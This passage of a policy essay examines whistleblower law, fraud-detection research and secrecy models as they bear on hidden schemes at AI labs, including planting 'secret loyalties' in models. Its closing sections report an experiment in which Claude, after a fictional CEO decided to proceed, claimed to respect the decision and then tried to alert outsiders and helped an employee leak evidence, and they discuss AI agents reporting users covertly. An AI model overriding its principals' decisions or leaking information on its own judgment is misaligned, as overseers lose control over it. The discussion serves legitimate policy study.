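Labs have secrets worth protecting, and OpenAI had recent cause to worry about spying. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, though it does not link that case to the three researchers. If a company let employees decide for themselves which secrets to share with outside friends, it would soon have few left, even if they meant well.

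But safety researchers handle confidential information every day, and many need to discuss their work with people outside the company. If a company searched a year of a researcher's messages, it would probably find something that broke a broadly written rule. An executive who wanted to remove a critic could order such a search and wait for it to turn up a genuine violation.

The law can deal with this in principle. If a protected report prompted the search, the employee can argue that the company would not otherwise have found the violation, and so would not have dismissed them. To win, they would need evidence of why the search began, and the executive may never have written the reason down.

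Someone who suspected an insider scheme could easily get into this position. An engineer who finds unexplained examples in a model's training data would naturally ask an outside expert whether they could create a secret loyalty. If the executive behind the scheme learns of the conversation, reporting a suspected leak to the security team may be enough to get the engineer fired. The security staff could investigate honestly, find a real breach and recommend dismissal without hearing about the scheme. The engineer would be safer talking to a lawyer first, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity can cover that conversation but not one with a technical expert.

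Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could go further and name evaluators to whom staff may report a danger without punishment, or California could add approved evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients. However, a small nonprofit may be easier to hack than a government office, and its staff may later join a competitor. The state-assigned evaluators proposed in AB 1 might avoid some of these risks, and an employee who spoke to one would have a much stronger argument that they had told a government agency.

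## Have whistleblower laws exposed hidden wrongdoing in other industries?

Employees have exposed many large corporate frauds, but most fraud probably stays hidden, and there is little evidence that banning retaliation alone exposes much more of it. The evidence is better for rewarding whistleblowers and for penalties big enough to worry an employer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from accounting fraud and workplace safety, because AI labs have had too few known cases for a statistical study.

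### Theranos

Theranos was a private Silicon Valley company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed its machines could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. Like a frontier developer, it guarded its technology closely. It had staff sign strict NDAs and discouraged teams from discussing their work with one another.

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two recent graduates, worked at Theranos in 2013 and 2014. Cheung saw the company's own devices repeatedly fail quality checks and colleagues delete results that did not fit. Shultz noticed that when the company had to prove its accuracy to regulators, it ran the samples on ordinary commercial machines instead of its own. In March 2014 he described this practice to New York's health department under a false name, and an official replied that it would break the rules.

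Shultz and Cheung also raised their concerns inside the company. Shultz emailed Holmes and got a contemptuous reply from her deputy, Ramesh Balwani. Cheung went to her managers and then to Balwani. Both resigned that April. Shultz also told his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who sat on the company's board and believed Holmes.

Theranos went on selling tests for more than two years. In 2015 Shultz, Cheung and a former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, spoke to John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, who published his first article that October. Cheung also wrote that September to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived the same month and found failings that put patients in immediate danger. In July 2016 the agency revoked the California laboratory's certificate. A jury convicted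 Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

The company's lawyers accused Shultz of revealing trade secrets and pressed him to identify the reporter's other sources. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. A letter threatening a lawsuit reached Cheung at an address almost nobody knew, and she believed private investigators were following her.

Whistleblower law did little for either of them. California's section 1102.5 mainly bars employers from punishing employees, and both had resigned. Sarbanes-Oxley mostly didn't cover private companies, and the federal trade secret immunity that would have helped Cheung with her complaint didn't become law until 2016. None of these laws would have covered what the two told a reporter, even though it took a newspaper as well as a regulator to stop Theranos.

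### How often employees expose fraud

Theranos was private, so it falls outside the best-known research on who uncovers corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find whoever first set the exposure in motion. They credit the exposure of Enron, for example, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive known as the Enron whistleblower.

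In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' role partly to the evidence they come across in their ordinary work, which an outsider would have to search for.

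The main weakness of this research is that it covers only frauds that somebody caught. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may not have been fraud. The research may also undercount employees who exposed fraud, because journalists can leave confidential sources out of their stories.

Employees played a bigger role in a larger but less selective set of cases. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they revealed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

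These are frauds against the employer, such as theft, kickbacks and false invoices. An executive who secretly uses a lab's model to trade for personal profit is doing something similar. But ACFE asked each investigator to describe only the largest case they had completed in the past two years, and only if they were reasonably sure who had done it. The figures therefore leave out undetected and unsolved frauds.

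*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. "The only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught," Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023). Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them with unusual suspicion. The paper compares how often old frauds then emerged at these companies and at similar companies with other auditors.

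Suppose that 3% of Andersen's former clients were caught committing fraud, compared with 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny caught at most a third of it. The best estimate from the real data was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%. The true figure may be lower, since even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some frauds.

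The method depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found no difference in the quality of Andersen's audits, though the firm's reputation makes the assumption sound doubtful. The result varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for fraud that auditors detect to 52% for misconduct that leads to a certain kind of SEC enforcement release.

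Together, the two papers give a rough idea of how much corporate fraud employees make public. Employees exposed about 12% of the 216 known cases. If those cases represent between a third and a half of all fraud, employees exposed about 4–6% of the total. This estimate leaves out frauds that companies stopped quietly after an internal report, so employees may have ended more frauds than they exposed.

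### Protection from retaliation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers job protection, which lawmakers wanted to bring more employees forward. Among the externally exposed frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, the share attributed to employees instead fell from 18% before the act to 13% after it. This does not prove that the act failed, because auditors became much more active at the same time, which would reduce the employees' share even if just as many of them spoke up. The data also cover only about two years after the act.

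One likely reason is that the protection was hard to use. The law professor Richard Moberly studied Department of Labor decisions from the act's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals. Some of the others may have settled, and Congress has since closed the loophole for private subsidiaries that defeated many early claims. But a lab employee who saw those win rates would have had little reason to rely on the law.

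Even a worker who wins may not get their career back. Of the whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. Many said they would not do it again. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting fraud at Xerox, said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again". These people decided that speaking up was worth it, so those who kept quiet may have expected to lose even more.

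Other research suggests that employees do report more problems when losing their jobs would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial harm of being fired without changing whistleblower law. After these increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not simply groundless. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

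The findings concern hazards like unguarded machines, which a worker can see and an inspector can check. Unemployment benefits would also matter little to highly paid lab engineers. For them, the closest equivalent may be a guarantee of keeping their equity.

Making reporting less burdensome may not help employees who do not know where to report. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes and doubt that regulators will investigate. Regulators increasingly publicise their enforcement cases to address this. California's Attorney General has no successful SB 53 whistleblower case to publicise yet.

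### Rewards

The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. These suits are most useful in industries such as health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries.

Health care might differ for other reasons, and the study tested several. Employees in other heavily regulated industries were not especially likely to speak up. Industries with more layers of management had fewer employee whistleblowers, but this did not explain the gap. Rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since the share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in health care than elsewhere. The sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, so a handful of cases could change the result considerably.

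The rewards were also very large, with three whistleblowers whose cases had settled receiving $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years. The SEC's recent awards are far smaller on average, and an employee who reports a dangerous model under SB 53 can expect no reward.

Employees also have motives other than money. In about a third of the cases with a known whistleblower, Dyck and colleagues saw signs that the employee wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud. An engineer whose boss asks for strange additions to a model's training data might report for the same reason, but only if the engineer thinks adding them could be illegal.

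### Do these laws prevent wrongdoing?

A whistleblower law could work without producing any reports, if managers behave better because they fear that someone will talk. Counting whistleblowers cannot measure this effect, because a law that deterred every scheme would have none to expose.

The best evidence on the SEC's reward programme comes from Berger and Lee. The programme applied to almost every public company at once, which left no obvious comparison group, so they used state laws modelled on the False Claims Act. Some of these laws already let whistleblowers claim rewards for reporting frauds that harmed state pension funds. Companies in which those funds had invested had therefore faced the risk of rewarded whistleblowing for years, while for other companies it was new.

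Fraud-risk scores fell by up to 22% at companies that had not faced the state laws once the federal programme began, according to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work*. The score estimates the likelihood of misstatement from patterns in a company's published accounts, so managers might have learned to produce less suspicious accounts without becoming more honest. No comparable score exists for AI labs, which publish no figures from which an outsider could infer that somebody had misused a model.

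Workplace injuries are useful evidence because they are harder to disguise. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied the public policy exception, the doctrine that failed Todd Jarrell in West Virginia. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. The researchers compared states before and after adoption with states that had not adopted it, and found that the exception reduced workplace injury and illness rates by 11–13%. Employers also complied better with safety rules, which suggests that they had made workplaces safer.

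Statutory protections had less consistent effects, reducing injuries more in states with heavier penalties for employers. Under the public policy exception, workers could win punitive damages, which can be very large, but employers who broke the federal ban on retaliating over safety complaints faced no fine. In a 1990 government report that Johnson and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of OSHA's own inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear. SB 53, with its maximum fine of $10,000, looks much more like the weak statutes than the strong ones.

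The exception protected workers who claimed compensation for injuries as well as those who reported hazards, and the research cannot fully separate the two effects. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from employers trying to avoid expensive claims. Employers could also respond easily, by fixing a machine or training a worker. An executive planning a secret scheme can respond to the threat of a whistleblower by abandoning the scheme, but also by involving fewer people in it.

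### Internal reporting systems

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a large number of internal complaints can be a good sign. They found that companies whose staff made more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. Their records came from NAVEX Global, which supplies reporting systems to more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

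That does not show the reports caused the improvement. A company with honest managers may both encourage complaints and get into less trouble. ACFE found a similar pattern. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with formal reporting systems and 17 months at those without, but the organisations with reporting systems may also have had better controls in general.

The finding still gives a lab's board a reason to worry if its anonymous channel receives no reports. It is less informative about a scheme run by the people who control the channel, because few lawsuits and fines might mean only that they had kept the problem inside the company.

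### From accounting fraud to AI schemes

The research is most relevant to schemes that resemble ordinary fraud. The table compares accounting fraud and Theranos with three schemes an AI lab employee might notice.

| | Did it break a clear law? | What could an investigator check? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud | Yes | Accounts, invoices and bank records | The SEC and prosecutors |
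| Theranos | Yes | Laboratory records, and repeat tests at another laboratory | The federal laboratory regulator, the SEC and prosecutors |
| Secret trading on a model's forecasts | Probably | Brokerage records and usage logs | The SEC and prosecutors |
| Secret loyalty in a model | Perhaps not until someone sells the model | Training data and the model itself, if the company hands them over | Unclear before a sale; prosecutors after a fraudulent one |
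| Political use of a private model | Often not | Usage logs, if they exist | Often nobody |

For the trading scheme, the rates from other industries are a reasonable starting point, because an employee could report a suspicious payment and the SEC could get the brokerage records without understanding how the model worked. A secret loyalty is harder to confirm. A doctor who doubted a Theranos result could send the patient to another laboratory, but nobody outside an AI company can repeat a test on an unreleased model without the company's help.

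Theranos also came under serious scrutiny only after it began selling tests to the public in 2013. Until then, a laboratory inspector had few patient results to examine. An AI lab may keep a model internal and never sell access to it. The lab's employees are then more important as witnesses, but fewer officials can confirm what they saw.

Lab employees could be more effective whistleblowers than employees in older industries. Computers record much of what a model does, and many staff joined because they cared about the risks of AI, so they may be more willing to report a danger than an accountant is to report a false invoice. But none of the research measures this, and executives may be able to switch off the logs.

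Timing could matter as much as the chance of detection. The typical fraud in ACFE's data lasted 12 months before anyone caught it. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost more than nine times as much. A lab's lead with a new model may last only weeks or months. An executive who went undetected for as long as those in the data could exploit that lead and finish long before an investigation began. Exposure could still lead to a prosecution and discourage the next scheme, but it might come too late to undo the executive's gains, especially political power.

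## Do the protections make a secret scheme harder to conceal?

Whistleblower protections probably make a scheme harder to conceal if it needs dozens of people. They help much less if a few loyal insiders can run it, especially if AI does most of the work. In either case, a report achieves little unless it reaches someone who can understand it and act while the scheme is still running.

### A simple model

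Suppose N people know enough about a scheme to report it, and each does so with probability p, whatever the others do. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all N stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one report is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the table, each person has a 2% chance of reporting without legal protection and a 4% chance with it. Both figures are invented, because there are too few known cases at AI labs to estimate real ones.

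| People who know | Chance of a report without protection (2% each) | Chance of a report with protection (4% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 33% | 56% |
| 50 | 64% | 87% |
| 200 | 98% | Over 99% |

A scheme involving 50 people has a reasonable chance of staying secret without protection, but probably won't with it. With five people, protection nearly doubles the chance of a report, but the scheme still has a better than 80% chance of staying secret. With 200, somebody would almost certainly talk even without protection. Protection therefore matters most when a scheme needs many people, but not so many that a leak is almost certain anyway. On these figures, the gain is largest at about 34 people.

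Plotters can also cancel the effect of the protections by telling fewer people. If the protections raise each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 4%, cutting the group from 50 people to 25 leaves the chance of at least one report about the same.

### Estimates from real conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a similar model that also accounts for time, to test claims such as a faked moon landing. In the model, each person has a small chance p of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose, so a group of N people leaks at a yearly rate of φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the group stays the same size, the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

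To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that came out:

- **PRISM**, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA): 30,000 people for 6 years.
- **The Tuskegee study**, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis: 6,700 people for 25 years.
- **The FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence:** 500 people for 6 years.

He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. That put p at about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest figure, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

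People usually cite this model to argue that big secrets come out, but it predicts that secrets shared by only a few people are much less likely to. For 50 people over one year, the chance of exposure is 0.02% with Grimes's lowest estimate and 1.2% with his highest. Grimes thought that when secrets last, it is probably more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

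These percentages depend heavily on how many people knew. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, choosing a high number to get a minimum estimate of p. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 30 people knew about PRISM, the same method gives a p of about 0.4% a year, and a 50-person scheme then has a 17% chance of exposure within a year, compared with 0.02% using Grimes's count.

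In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) adds that all three examples are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, and including them would lower the estimate of p. Three is also a very small sample, and the cases have little in common. For example, researchers published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, while the men in the study did not know what was happening to them.

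Hagen also discusses an objection from the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been a conspirator. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst worked for or with the institutions involved and discovered what others were doing. For an AI lab, this suggests that N should include everyone who could notice a scheme, such as the staff who allocate chips and review code. Plotters have less control over who sees evidence of the scheme than over whom they recruit.

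The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When a group shrank because its members died, the formula treated the group as if it had always been its current size. The chance that the secret had already come out could therefore fall over time, as though the public had forgotten it. Robbins and the economist Richard Tol challenged the equations within a week, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and that March Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of the leak rate over the whole period:

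1 − exp(−∫φ dt), with the integral running from 0 to t.

The main results did not change, because they assumed a group of constant size. Robbins agrees that large groups struggle to keep secrets but says everyone already knew this.

### Why people do not decide independently

Both models treat each person's decision as separate from everyone else's. Grimes makes this explicit in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, and also describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that the chance of a leak next month does not depend on what has happened so far.

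Neither assumption fits a workplace. Employees of one lab share the same managers, contracts and rumours, so a single event can make all of them more or less willing to speak. Suppose a lab of 50 people is equally likely to be one where each person would report with probability 4% or one where everyone is too frightened to report. The average probability is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 64% to 44%. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, the dismissals reduced p for many people at once, and a large staff offered less protection than its size suggests.

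People may also hold back because they expect somebody else to report. If so, each witness becomes less likely to report as the number of witnesses rises, and the 50th witness adds very little to the chance that anyone reports.

A well-publicised law or a successful case could make a whole staff more willing to report. One person's report may also encourage a second. The second report would not change the chance of a first, but it could make investigators take the first more seriously. Employees who have each seen one odd thing may need to compare notes before any of them has enough to report. An executive who discourages teams from talking to each other, as Theranos did, can therefore make a report less likely without threatening anyone.

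### Recruits and loyalists

The model starts with a scheme already under way, so it leaves out any scheme that the law prevents. An executive tempted by trading profits may decide that they are not worth the risk of a colleague going to the SEC. The research on fraud and workplace injuries gives some support for this kind of deterrence.

Recruiting helpers is also risky, because anyone who refuses knows about the plan and has no involvement to hide. Suppose an executive needs two engineers and has to ask four before two agree. If each of the two who refuse has a 20% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 36%. If protection raises each person's chance to 40%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. These figures are invented too, but they show how the law could matter even for a small scheme. An SEC award might also tempt a helper to report the scheme.

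The executive can respond by asking only people who are very unlikely to refuse, such as old friends or colleagues who share their political aims. If each of five loyal people has a 0.5% chance of reporting, protection that doubles each person's chance raises the chance of a report from about 2.5% to 5%. Someone seeking political power may also expect to control the authorities before they can prosecute, so the threat of prosecution would have little effect. Forethought is more hopeful about deterrence, suggesting that leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

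### Fewer human witnesses

AI can reduce the number of people whose help an executive needs for a secret scheme. Forethought warns that a small group could use AI to develop weapons without "any human workers who might whistleblow".

Labs have already given AI models some of the work in which employees might notice a secret scheme. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, for example, generates data as well as code. Engineers who write training examples themselves are well placed to notice a batch that no team recognises, but they may never see a batch written by a model. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed how much AI agents can do without a human noticing.

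Neither example shows how many human witnesses remain. People still allocate computing power, approve access and pay the bills, and they may still read the code even when AI writes much of it. But losing some of these witnesses could make a report much less likely. If AI replaced 40 of the 50 people in the table, the chance of a report would fall from 87% to 34%, even with legal protection.

The 2026 post *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that, as AI takes over research and development, the remaining employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise misconduct. AI would then reduce p as well as N. The loss of knowledge would also make the law less useful, because an engineer who cannot explain why some training data looks wrong will struggle to show reasonable cause for a report.

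Forethought recommends keeping different human teams in charge of different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work. This would preserve some witnesses and make it harder for one person to control the whole process. It would also slow a lab down, so a company racing its competitors may not do it unless the law requires it.

### From a report to action

Two of Grimes's own examples show that years can pass between the first report and any change, so it is too generous to count any report as a success, as has been done in the model so far. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic work, and they ignored them. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until Buxtun's disclosure to the press in 1972.

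Officials who receive a whistleblower's report about an AI lab also need to understand it. An SEC investigator can follow a suspicious payment, but an official who has never worked with a large model may struggle to interpret usage logs or training data. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General both need access to specialist expertise, and should work closely together to assess new threats and possible violations.

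The authorities may also be too slow. After the Hugging Face attack, California's Attorney General took about three months to move from a formal investigation of OpenAI to a lawsuit. That is fairly quick for a case of this size, and it helped that OpenAI had made the attack public itself. An investigator starting with one employee's suspicion would probably need longer, perhaps longer than the lab's lead with a new model lasts. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. Exposure does not mean that the plotters failed if they already have what they wanted.

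Suppose an authority understands half of the reports it receives and acts in time on half of those. With 50 people, the chance of stopping the scheme would be about 16% without protection and 22% with it, so the gain from protection shrinks from 23 percentage points to 6. Under these assumptions, a state would achieve more by hiring experts and doubling the share of reports it understood than by doubling employees' willingness to report.

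### A failsafe behind wider transparency

Forethought describes legal protections for whistleblowers and secure reporting channels as a "failsafe" that should bring important information to light if other kinds of transparency fail. It does not rely on whistleblowers as its main protection against a coup.

Those other kinds would give outsiders regular information without waiting for an employee to take a risk. Forethought wants labs to share what their models can do, including models used only internally, and who is using them, why, and with how much computing power. Labs would also share the rules they train models to follow, their safeguards and their assessments of the risk of a coup. They could keep sensitive details from the public, but would have to show them to a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies. Independent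 auditors would check the information for accuracy.

In the simple model, this increases N. It also adds witnesses whom the executive did not choose and cannot dismiss. An auditor with a list of every large computing project could ask about one with no research group attached, even if every employee involved was loyal. Employees could also compare the list with what they see at work, and a false entry might give them clear grounds for a report.

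Sharing so much could expose trade secrets or help foreign spies, so Forethought would limit the most sensitive information to trusted recipients. A powerful leader might also remove many safeguards while preparing to seize power. Forethought replies that a company cannot remove government oversight on its own, and that safeguards will be harder to abandon if labs have made them efficient and explained why they matter.

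Whistleblower protection is most useful against secret schemes when someone falsifies the information a lab shares. But if an executive has switched off the logs, an employee may have no evidence to show, just as an auditor has none to check.

### AI systems that report misuse

If AI replaces the human witnesses, it might also make some of the reports they would have made. Forethought proposes that labs configure models to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. *AIs as Whistleblowers* extends the idea to theft, sabotage and breaches of a company's safety framework. In its example, an AI agent that is improving a training system finds that an outside account can access unreleased models. It discovers that the person it is working for set up this access and disabled the security alerts, and it reports the evidence without telling that person.

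An agent like this could read far more code and messages than any employee, and it would have no career to lose. It would also make the workforce a risk to the plotters.

Current rules at two leading labs discourage AI models from whistleblowing without authorisation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rules for its models, which forbid "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". Anthropic's rules for Claude favour raising concerns or declining the task. One reason for caution is that a model may be wrong about its user's guilt, and a report cannot be taken back. Refusal is safer in that respect and can still obstruct a scheme, but it does not warn anyone else.

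An experiment led by Lynch shows what can happen without an authorised channel. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes how the researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated Anthropic safety team and told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Claude found conflicting safety results for a model the company was about to release. It emailed a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, who replied that he had seen the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude told him it respected the decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

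Lynch called this "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical, and asked who would be accountable for a leak that no human had ordered. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in a real office.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes allowing AI systems to report on the companies behind them only within a formal process. An AI would normally report to internal compliance staff first. If they failed to act, or the case was urgent, the report could go to an independent auditor or a regulator. Someone would check the claim before acting on it, which partly addresses Lynch's concern about accountability. If a lab's leaders were running the scheme, the urgent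 route would be essential because reporting to internal staff first could warn them.

False alarms are a serious practical problem. Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks a year at a lab, and ten of them involve real misconduct. If the agents report nine of those ten but also wrongly report one in every thousand innocent tasks, reviewers will receive about 1,000 false reports and nine true ones. These figures are invented, but when misconduct is rare, even a small error rate can make the real cases hard to find among the false reports.

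Legitimate and illegitimate requests can also look alike. A safety researcher may train a hidden loyalty into a test model to see whether auditors can detect it, and Forethought accepts that an AI might struggle to tell this work from a real plot. Forethought suggests either allowing such work but logging it so that reviewers can later check it against the researcher's official duties, or requiring several people to approve it.

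*AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that colleagues might trust each other less if their AI assistants could report them, and that someone could fabricate evidence to damage a rival. It expects little extra loss of privacy, because the assistants would use only the access they already had and labs are already planning much more internal monitoring. That monitoring alone might catch most misconduct, but separate reports would be useful if someone had compromised the monitoring team. An assistant might need storage and reasoning that its user could not see in order to hide an investigation from a suspect. A misaligned AI could use the same privacy to plot, so the lab's monitors would still need access to both.

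Companies have little reason to adopt AI whistleblowing voluntarily. Slavkovik and colleagues point to the cost, the loss of control over information and the risk that hackers could exploit a reporting channel. A lab could also install the system and quietly sabotage it. California's whistleblower laws protect employees, so they would not stop executives from retraining or switching off a model that had reported them. The law has also not settled who would be liable for a wrongful report by an AI, or whether whistleblower protections would cover the engineers who built the AI to make such reports.
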